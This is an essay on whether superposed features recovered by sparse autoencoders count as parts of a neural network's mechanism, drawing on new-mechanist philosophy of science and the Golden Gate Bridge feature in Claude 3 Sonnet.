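# Are superposed features parts of a neural network's mechanism, or signs of an integrated computation?

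## Features, superposition and the question of parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by working out what happens inside it. Many of them start from three working assumptions, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out: a network holds the variables of its computation in internal states, often called features; successive layers combine these features in structured circuits; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can describe.

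On this picture, features are components of a network, much as valves and chambers are components of a heart. But networks appear to store far more features than they have units, so the features have to share units. If researchers can still recover the features one by one, are those features parts of the network's mechanism? Or does the way the network computes with them make the computation one undivided process? If it is undivided, a complete and accurate list of features could still leave out how the network gets from input to output.

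### Neurons, directions and properties

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0 outputs 2 when its inputs are 3 and 1, and 0 when they are 1 and 3. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that improve the network's output.

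The state of a layer with d neurons is a list of d numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of this space. The space also has many other directions, such as the diagonal along which two neurons become more active together.

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote a layer's state as the sum of its feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. One reason they give for expecting this arrangement is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, which can pick out a direction in one step. The best-known evidence for it is that the differences between the vectors for certain words seem to line up with gender or royalty.

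The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the properties that humans understand, but were unhappy with this because a network that predicts protein structures might track a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed. Their working definition was instead a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

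The word "feature" also has two meanings. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) collected passages in which interpretability researchers use it for a dog's snout in a photograph, and others in which they use it for something inside the network that detects snouts. Philosophers of mind call the thing inside the system that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The question about parts concerns the vehicle, because a direction in the network's activation space might be part of the network, but a snout could not be. "Feature" here therefore means the direction, not the property it represents.

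### Two features in one number

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a layer with d neurons can hold more than d features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition when the value of each feature can still be read. The smallest case has two features and one dimension, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through it in full in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

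Let f1 and f2 be the values of the two features, each 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise. The layer stores a single number, h = f1 − f2, so the two features point in opposite directions. Applying ReLU to h reads the first feature, and applying it to −h reads the second.

| f1 | f2 | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
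| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four rows are correct. In the last row, the two features cancel, leaving the layer in the same state as when neither is active.

The error from that failure depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, both are active with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. This is about 89% at p = 0.1 and about 99% at p = 0.01. The alternative is to use the single number for one feature and drop the other, which gives a total error of p, compared with 2p² when the features share the number. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the total error by a factor of fifty.

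The ReLU is essential here. A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. This is because f1 and f2 contribute equally to the variance of h, and a linear readout can't separate their contributions. At p = 0.01 the best linear estimate of f1 is h/2 + 0.01. It gives 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, so it misses by about a half in both cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear test doesn't show that a feature is absent from a layer.

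Interference is the error that other active features add to the reading of one feature, and sparsity means that only a few features are active on any one input. Superposition relies on sparsity to limit interference. For example, three features can be represented by directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. When one of them is active with strength t, readouts along the three directions give t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the two negative values, so the recovery is perfect. When all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this state from one with no active features. Some overlap is unavoidable once the number of features m exceeds the number of dimensions d. For directions of unit length, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct features, come to at least m(m − d)/d.

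Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise through training alone. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. A real layer has far more room than a plane because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the geometry they found carries over to large networks.

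### Neurons that respond to several things

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, which is easier to observe. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such a neuron, because a network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, though polysemanticity can also have other causes.

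In a layer with two neurons and two features, each feature might lie along one neuron's axis. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, so someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would find the features mixed. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so reading one picks up nothing from the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

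Neurons can also respond to several things without superposition for reasons other than rotation. A LessWrong post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that a network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, although there are only two quantities and neither is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to train superposition away. They forced a network to activate only one neuron at a time, and the neurons still responded to several things. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one property, the average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls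 to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two properties.

A mixed neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Mixed neurons also don't make a whole layer unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a language model's activity in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of learned features.

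### How a sparse autoencoder estimates features

Experimenters know what the features are in the toy cases, but in a trained language model researchers have to find the feature directions from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer of the language model. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

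An SAE works in two steps. Its encoder takes the layer's state x, computes a long list of weighted sums and applies ReLU to each, which gives activations a₁, a₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder holds a dictionary with one direction vᵢ for every entry in the list, and rebuilds the state as a constant plus a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … Training then minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt state. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so the SAE does best when it can account for each state with a few entries, and the constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and a latent is an estimate of a feature. It may be a bad one.

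Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because more powerful algorithms might recover information that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's own layers, so it should have about the same power to separate features.

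The training formula has no term for what the language model does next, so a latent's effect on the model's output can serve as an independent check. For the same reason, good reconstruction alone is weak evidence about the model's mechanism. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Korznikov and colleagues, who built SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they thought it significant that similar features appeared in different models.

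### Storing and computing

The discussion so far concerns storage, where a value enters a layer, shares space with other values, and comes out roughly intact. A network also has to compute new values from old ones, and sharing neurons has different consequences for computation than for storage.

Elhage and colleagues used the absolute value of a number as a small example. A ReLU network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two neurons, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x). A network that handled a hundred such numbers separately would need two hundred neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on sparse inputs with fewer neurons than it had numbers to process. In the trained network, several neurons together produced each output, and each neuron contributed to more than one output. In one arrangement they traced, an input raised an unrelated output, a second neuron pushed that output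 back down, and a final ReLU removed the negative remainder.

Computing many features in a small network is also harder than storing them. A layer of width d can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with d. But Shi and colleagues, citing work by Adler and Shavit, report that for certain families of logical tasks, a network of that width with fixed depth and precision can compute only about d²/log d outputs. Some explicit constructions still compute more new features than they have neurons.

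The dispute over parts depends on the difference between storing features and computing with them. Two features that a layer merely stores can be said to share a space, since the right readout recovers each one. In a layer that computes, a neuron adds contributions from several features and outputs zero if the total is negative. Whether the total is negative depends on all of those features together, and the result feeds several outputs. A researcher may still be able to read |x| and |y| separately at the end, but that doesn't establish that the network had one operation for x and another for y. A defender of parts can reply that it doesn't matter which neurons performed the computation, so long as each feature has its own causes and effects. That reply might be right, but it needs evidence about operations, which a list of recovered features doesn't provide.

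A network can also hold information that it does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many regions of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will classify it.

### Networks as objects of mechanistic science

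Several philosophers have proposed treating interpretability as a search for mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied the way biologists study organisms, by breaking the system's behaviour down into simpler functions, assigning each function to a component, and testing the assignment by manipulating the system. They stress that a component need not be a single neuron and may be a pattern spread across many. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. It spans five layers and some 50,000 parameters, and its discoverers understood it well enough to set the weights of a working copy by hand. Interpretability researchers have moved toward a similar view. For example, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from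 the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, for whom a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organization.

The curve circuit is an easier case because its discoverers could start from individual neurons that detect curves. Superposition removes that starting point, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies it as a central obstacle to localization, the step of assigning a function to a component. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and think that different ways of dividing it may suit different purposes, as they do in the life sciences. This seems reasonable, and it would make the choice between neurons and features somewhat less important, since both could count as parts under different descriptions. Researchers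 would still have to specify what the parts do under each description. Philosophers of science have tests for such claims, and a separate category, the integrated system, for wholes whose operations nobody can assign part by part.

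## The tests a part must pass, and what an integrated system is

The tests come from the new mechanism, a movement in the philosophy of science that grew out of studies of biology and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces the movement's earliest clear statement to *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. New mechanists noticed that life scientists often explain something by taking a system apart and showing how the pieces work together, and seldom by deducing it from a law.

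### What a mechanism is

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Stuart Glennan's early definition, which *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) quotes, describes a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through parts that interact according to direct causal laws. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the definition in Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's *Explanation* (2005), which describes a mechanism in terms of parts, operations and organization. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, finds that such definitions differ more in language than in content.

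Organization separates a mechanism from a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains changes nothing, whereas a clock stops working if someone swaps two of its wheels.

A mechanism is also always for some phenomenon, and a piece of the system can matter to one phenomenon but not to another. A hubcap is a piece of a car, but it doesn't help make the car move. New mechanists often reserve the word "component" for a piece that contributes to the phenomenon, and they call its contribution constitutive relevance. Most of the tests below are meant to separate components from other pieces.

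### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver's test, mutual manipulability, appeared in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Call the whole system S and its behaviour ψ, and call the candidate X and its activity φ. X's φ-ing is a component of the mechanism for S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

1. Parthood: X is a part of S.
2. Bottom-up: some change to X's φ-ing would change S's ψ-ing.
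3. Top-down: some change to S's ψ-ing would change X's φ-ing.

Suppose S is a rat finding its way through a maze and X is a group of cells in its brain. In a bottom-up experiment, researchers silence or stimulate the cells and watch whether the rat still finds its way. In a top-down experiment, they put the rat in the maze and record whether the cells become active.

Craver also gave a condition for irrelevance, under which X is not a component if changing X never changes S's behaviour and changing S's behaviour never changes X. This doesn't cover cases where the dependence runs only one way, but his examples suggest how to treat them. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his discussion of blood flow, which rises in the brain when a person performs a mental task. Preventing the rise would not stop them performing it, so Craver excludes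 blood flow from the mechanism even though it passes the top-down condition.

Bottom-up experiments are easy to misread. Bechtel and Richardson repeat an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, in which a radio starts to hum after someone removes a resistor. The experiment shows that the resistor affects the sound, but not that its function was to suppress hum. To work out what it does in a working radio, we need to know how the other components work with it. Stimulation experiments can also mislead, since a component that triggers an effect may not be the one that normally produces it. Ablation and steering, the corresponding experiments on neural networks, have the same problems.

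The parthood condition gets much less attention. Neuroscientists can usually take it for granted because a group of cells occupies an identifiable place in the brain, but feature directions that overlap in the same neurons have no separate places. The three features from earlier lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If an experimenter removes one by deleting everything along its direction, this also damages the other two. They collapse onto a single line, pointing opposite ways, and the reading of each falls to 75% of its former strength.

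Bechtel and Richardson say that a functional unit need not be spatially contiguous, but this does little to show that superposed features are separate parts. A city's police force and postal service are both spread across the city, but they are separate because no one works for both. Overlapping features share neurons, so they are more like two services with the same staff.

A vibrating guitar string is one precedent for parts of this kind. It has a fundamental tone and several overtones, each of which involves the whole string. Physicists explain the sound by treating these tones as components, so perhaps parts don't have to occupy separate places. Someone who calls features parts could adopt this view, but would then need to say what makes something a part, if not its location. Craver's test can't answer that question because it takes parthood as given.

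### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

In 2016, Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a separate difficulty with the top-down condition. Craver required ideal interventions, a notion he took from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on one variable can affect a second variable only through the first.

A drug that makes the heart beat faster must also change what the heart's muscle cells do, because the heart can't speed up unless they change. On Craver's view, the relation between the heart and its cells isn't causal, because a whole does not cause its own parts to act. So the faster heartbeat doesn't cause the change in the cells, and the drug must affect them by a path that doesn't go through the heartbeat. That breaks the rule for ideal interventions. The same is true of any whole whose behaviour can't change without a change in its parts.

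The objection is serious for the test as Craver stated it. If mutual manipulability is necessary for being a component, nothing is a component, and if it is only sufficient, nobody can use it to show that something is a component.

Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by changing what counts as the phenomenon. They treat it as a relation between an input and an output, so that experimenters "intervene on the whole" simply by setting the input. A component is then something that lies causally between the two. To establish this, researchers need three results:

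- When they supply the input but inhibit the candidate, the output changes or disappears.
- When they stimulate the candidate, the output appears.
- When they supply the input and get the output in the normal way, the candidate is active.

The activity researchers produce artificially must also be of the same kind as natural activity, and the two ranges must overlap. An effect that appears only when researchers drive a candidate far beyond its normal activity would not meet this condition.

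The three philosophers offer these results as sufficient but not necessary for being a component. A person with two healthy kidneys can lose one without any change in the concentration of the blood, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys belong to the mechanism. The revised test also drops the requirement that a component be a spatial part of the whole, a change the three regard as a side benefit. This removes an obstacle to counting overlapping features as components, but it does so by leaving open whether they are parts in the ordinary sense.

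Baumgartner and Casini think the reply gives up too much. Craver wanted constitutive relevance to be something other than causation, but on the new account it is just a position in a causal chain. The account also can't rule anything out, since a candidate that fails the test might still be a component, like the kidney. Changing an input also differs from changing an input–output relation. Tapping a nematode worm on the head makes it move, but changing how it responds to taps would take something like rewiring its nervous system.

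Baumgartner and Casini's most useful criticism is that a candidate can pass all three experiments without carrying any effect from the input to the output. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and in their example, testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can never bring testosterone below that threshold, both causal links are real, but the drug never makes hair grow by that route. They also construct a more elaborate system in which a candidate responds to the input in one background condition and affects the output only in two others, so nothing ever travels through it from input to output. The candidate would still pass every experiment, with matching activity, if researchers ran the three experiments in different conditions.

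The remedy is to test the whole route in one fixed background. Researchers change the input, hold the other routes at the values they would have had without the change, and see whether the output still responds. This is very hard to do in a brain but fairly practical in an artificial network, where researchers can rerun the same input as often as they like with any internal value held fixed. So the philosophical dispute about wholes seems less pressing here than the practical lesson about routes. Even if one test shows that an input activates a feature and another shows that the feature can affect the output, the feature may not carry the input's effect on the output.

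### Detection by independent methods

The philosopher William Wimsatt called something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Craver adopted a version of this as a condition on components: people must be able to detect them with devices that differ in both their causal workings and the theory behind them. This condition addresses the worry that a candidate might be a product of the method that found it, which is different from the worry that manipulability addresses.

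Independence matters because agreement between methods is only informative if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If two methods each have a 10% chance of reporting a structure that isn't there, and their errors are unrelated, both will report it about 1% of the time. If the errors come from a step the methods share, that figure can stay at 10%, no matter how many methods with the same step researchers add.

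Bacteriologists learned from the mesosome that repeated sightings can share the same source of error. The mesosome was a folded membrane that appeared in electron micrographs of bacteria from the 1950s onwards. Many laboratories saw it, but they had prepared their samples with similar chemicals, which turned out to create the folds. Cells that researchers froze rapidly instead generally did not have them.

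Methods can be partly independent. Two runs of one algorithm on the same data differ only in their random starting points, so agreement between them rules out an accident of the starting point but not a bias in the algorithm. Agreement between algorithms that rest on different assumptions rules out more sources of error.

### Localization and near-decomposability

Something can be real, detectable and causally important without having an operation of its own. Decomposition, in Bechtel and Richardson's terms, is the division of a task into simpler operations. Localization then assigns each operation to a component. Researchers can sometimes infer that a component exists without seeing it, by selectively inhibiting it and observing the consequences. But localization commits them to the claim that something in the system performs each operation. Bechtel (1997) points out in *Dynamics and Decomposition*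 that the operations need not be the ones a person would list by thinking about the task in the abstract.

This approach assumes that the system can be divided, to some degree, into parts that behave independently. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of how independent the parts must be. In a nearly decomposable system, each subsystem's behaviour is approximately independent of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to fade. One can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, and needs only their average temperatures when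 predicting it over a day.

The important quantity is the strength of interactions within subsystems compared with those between them. In physics, Simon put the energies that bind protons and neutrons at about 140 million electron volts, those that hold molecules together at about 5, and those that fold large biological molecules at about half a volt. This gap is why chemists can usually ignore what happens inside a nucleus. Wimsatt suggested measuring the ratio directly, and Bechtel and Richardson note that the ratio could also be used to estimate how wrong a part-by-part model is likely to be.

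Strong interactions can greatly increase the number of quantities needed to describe a system. Bechtel and Richardson use the geneticist Richard Lewontin's example of predicting the genetic make-up of a population. If ten genes each come in two versions and are inherited independently, ten numbers describe the population, one frequency for each gene. If the genes are linked, the frequencies of whole combinations matter. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the description needs 1,023 numbers.

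Simon expected natural systems to be nearly decomposable, and he argued for this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces. One builds each watch in a single run and must start again after every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten pieces, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, and the second about 1,200. Simon reasoned that evolution should also favour systems with stable subassemblies.

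But units that start out separate may not stay that way. Bechtel and Richardson report a reply from Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins, who pointed out that units that evolve together tend to specialize and come to rely on one another. Simon's argument also doesn't carry over easily to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together and never has to put finished subassemblies in place. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network is nearly decomposable.

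### From one component to an integrated system

Bechtel and Richardson describe kinds of explanation that require progressively more interaction between components. Researchers studying how yeast ferments sugar into alcohol went through all of these kinds.

In direct localization, researchers assign the whole phenomenon to a single component. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice from crushed yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he attributed this to one enzyme, which he named zymase. Paul Broca had similarly assigned articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex in 1861. Such claims are seldom right, but researchers tend to learn from how they fail.

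In complex localization, researchers divide the phenomenon into several operations, assign each to a different component, and assume that the components interact in a simple, linear way. In the early twentieth century, biochemists such as Carl Neuberg treated fermentation as a sequence of reactions in which each product was the starting material for the next. On this account, each reaction can be studied alone.

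The sequence contains loops. One of the early reactions converts a molecule called NAD⁺ into another form, and the final reaction, which makes the alcohol, converts it back. If the final reaction stops, the cell runs out of NAD⁺ and the earlier one stops too. Such loops make fermentation what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system. Biochemists recognized several of them in the 1930s (Bechtel 1986, *Building Interlevel Theories*). Bechtel observes in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that the usual diagrams hide them by drawing these conversions to the side of the main pathway.

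Parts of an integrated system can still have operations of their own. Each enzyme in yeast catalyses its own reaction, and biochemists can identify that reaction, but they can't explain how fast it runs, or whether it runs at all, without considering the rest of the system. Bechtel says the same of the macaque visual system, his example of an integrated system in the brain. A well-known model of it has 32 regions with roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible, and most run in both directions. Even so, recordings from single cells suggest that different regions handle colour, shape and movement.

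Other integrated systems are harder to divide. Bechtel and Richardson say that mutual dependence may completely blur the distinctions between components, and they cite Levins's remark that it can be more useful to treat the cells of a simple organism as mere spatial subdivisions of it. Integration therefore comes in degrees, and only the most integrated systems have operations that nobody can assign part by part. Showing that a system is one of these takes stronger evidence than a few loops.

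### Does integration require mutual influence?

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson define an integrated system by contrast with a component system, their term for a nearly decomposable system. In a component system, each component's own nature determines what it does, and the organization of the whole imposes only secondary constraints. In an integrated system, organization plays a significant part in determining what the components do. Bechtel and Richardson give feedback and mutual correction as examples, and say that dependence between components is "frequently mutual". Influence in both directions is therefore typical of integrated systems, but the definition doesn't require it.

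Bechtel's later account is narrower. In 1997 he wrote that complex localizations assume processing that runs only forward, and that he and Richardson speak of integrated systems once researchers also find feedback. Many neural networks pass signals only forward while processing a single input, so on the 1997 account they would not be integrated during that pass. They could still be integrated on the 1993 definition if the network's organization helps determine what each component does.

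Neither account mentions shared use. The bloodstream carries oxygen from the lungs and hormones from the glands, but this alone doesn't make it hard to say what each organ does. Someone who infers integration from the fact that several features use the same neurons needs a separate argument that each feature's operation depends on the others.

Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. They conclude that we must either broaden the idea of mechanistic explanation to cover these cases or accept them as counterexamples to it. *Getting over Atomism* defends a middle position, contextualist decomposition, as an alternative to treating such systems as indivisible wholes. On a view of this kind, a part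 can do different things in different contexts and still be a part. This may suit neurons that serve many features, though a component's operation then takes longer to specify.

### Early neural networks

Bechtel and Richardson discuss connectionist networks, the simple ancestors of today's neural networks, in chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity*. The chapter, "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks", is in a part called "Emergent Mechanism", separate from the earlier chapter on integrated mechanisms. This suggests that they didn't regard such networks as just another case of integration, like metabolism.

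By 1997 Bechtel was stressing how far networks could divide labour. He described an experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, who built a system from three small networks and a fourth that selected among them. The system had to output either a letter's identity or its location. During training it came to use a network with no intermediate layer for location and one with an intermediate layer for identity, although nobody had assigned them these tasks.

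He also discussed double dissociations, in which one injury impairs one kind of reading but spares another, and a different injury does the reverse. Neuropsychologists had often taken this pattern as evidence of two separate pathways. But Plaut and colleagues produced it by damaging a single network, so the pattern alone doesn't establish separate pathways. Bechtel accepted this, but added that the network could behave this way only because different regions of it did different work. Both points seem right, so selective damage is evidence of some specialization but doesn't show how cleanly the operations divide.

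### Quarter-neurons

Even if a candidate passes every test so far, many other ways of dividing the same system may pass too. Franklin-Hall calls this the carving problem and argues that the new mechanists have no rule for solving it.

The example is a biological neuron, which releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels in the cell's membrane that open in sequence and let charged particles in. Franklin-Hall proposes a rival explanation that divides the neuron crosswise into four large chunks. The incoming signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases the signal. Every statement in this account is true and it describes real causes, but no biologist would accept it as an explanation.

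Quarter-neurons do well on the tests. They are robust, because standard instruments can detect their properties in several independent ways. They are also mutually manipulable, because changing the state of one quarter can make the neuron release its signal, and supplying the neuron's normal input changes the state of each quarter. Franklin-Hall also considers requiring that a component's relevant properties remain stable wherever the behaviour of the whole is stable. Quarter-neurons meet this requirement too, since the only properties that count are the ones that keep the neuron working.

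Franklin-Hall rejects one possible defence, that the right parts are simply the ones competent scientists use, because it describes scientific practice without explaining it. This defence would help even less in interpretability, where researchers still disagree about whether the parts should be neurons, features or something else.

Craver's and Wimsatt's tests are still worth applying, because something that only one method can detect, or that makes no difference to the output, is a poor candidate for a part, with exceptions such as the second kidney. But passing the tests is weak evidence until researchers know what else would pass. The most informative experiments therefore apply the same test to a feature and to its rivals, such as single neurons or random directions in the same layer.

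### Questions to put to a feature

Williams and colleagues argue that studying behaviour shows what a mechanism has to explain, and is not a lesser alternative to looking inside. So the first step is to specify the behaviour to which a feature supposedly contributes. Each of the philosophers' tests then becomes a question that an experiment or a calculation can address.

| Test | Question about the feature |
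|---|---|
| Parthood | What makes this direction a part of the network if other features use the same neurons? |
| Bottom-up manipulation | Does removing the feature, or changing it within its normal range, change the behaviour? |
| Top-down manipulation | Do inputs that produce the behaviour also activate the feature? |
| Causal route | On a single input, with other routes held fixed, does the feature carry an effect through to the output? |
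| Robustness | Do methods with different assumptions find the same feature? |
| Localization | Which operation does the feature perform, beyond being present when the operation takes place? |
| Near-decomposability | How accurately can researchers predict the feature's effect while ignoring the other active features? |
| Integration | Does the rest of the network help to settle what the feature does, or does the feature only share neurons with others? |
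| Carving | Would a neuron, a random direction or a different set of features do equally well? |

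## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and manipulation in both directions

The best-known feature in any language model is probably the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It is a good first case because there is evidence for both of the directions that mutual manipulability requires. Text about the bridge activates the feature, and activating the feature makes the model write about the bridge.

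### How Anthropic found the feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, since earlier studies had used much smaller ones. They took their data from the middle of the model's residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

They trained three SAEs on this data, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token (a word or a piece of a word), and each SAE accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. Even this dictionary was incomplete, since the model could list every London borough but the researchers found features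 for only about 60% of them.

The bridge feature is one entry in the largest dictionary. Strictly speaking it is a latent, but "the bridge feature" is the usual name.

### Text about the bridge raises the feature

For the top-down half of the test, researchers give the model text about the bridge and check whether the feature activates. Templeton and colleagues found that essentially all the passages that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge. When they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example they show. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

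To check how specific the feature is, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored very well, but weak ones often came from text about other landmarks or with no clear connection. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that by Anthropic's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where the feature is active. The critique compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that is accurate only in extreme cases.

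Templeton and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, and that rounding small ones down to zero can make features more specific with little loss in reconstruction. This is reasonable if weak activations don't affect the model's behaviour, but that needs checking. A comment in the discussion of the critique gives an example where they would matter. If a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, someone who understands only strong bridge activations can't explain what the later feature does when the bridge feature is only weakly active.

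Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how often the feature fails to respond to text about the bridge, and they offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. Still, the top-down evidence is good. In the examples they tried, mentions of the bridge reliably activate the feature strongly, across languages and even in images, and strong activation rarely comes from anything else.

### Raising the feature changes the text

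For the bottom-up half, the researchers fixed the feature at a chosen value and let the model write. They call this clamping, and it works as follows. The SAE splits the layer's state x into a reconstruction and a remainder that it can't explain. The researchers change one latent's activation from its current value a to a new value c, rebuild the state from the altered list, and add the remainder back. Everything except the one latent cancels out, so the new state is

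x + (c − a)v

where v is the latent's direction. In text that has nothing to do with the bridge, a is normally zero, and clamping simply adds cv. The researchers did this at every token.

Anthropic's researchers set c to ten times the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data. According to Anthropic, when someone then asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge and described its form as "the iconic bridge itself", instead of answering that it was an AI without one. Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. The examples in its announcement of the demo, *Golden Gate Claude*, include advice to spend $10 on the bridge toll and a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

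The researchers labeled the Golden Gate Bridge feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the label also predicted how the feature would affect the output. The same was true of other features in more demanding tests. One feature responds to errors in computer code. Clamping it high made the model produce an error message for correct code, and clamping it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the error. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. Clamping it at five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

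### How far outside the normal range?

Craver, Glennan and Povich require a component's artificial activity to overlap with its natural range. Ten times the observed maximum is far outside that range. Templeton and colleagues say they usually had to leave the observed range to get interesting results. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

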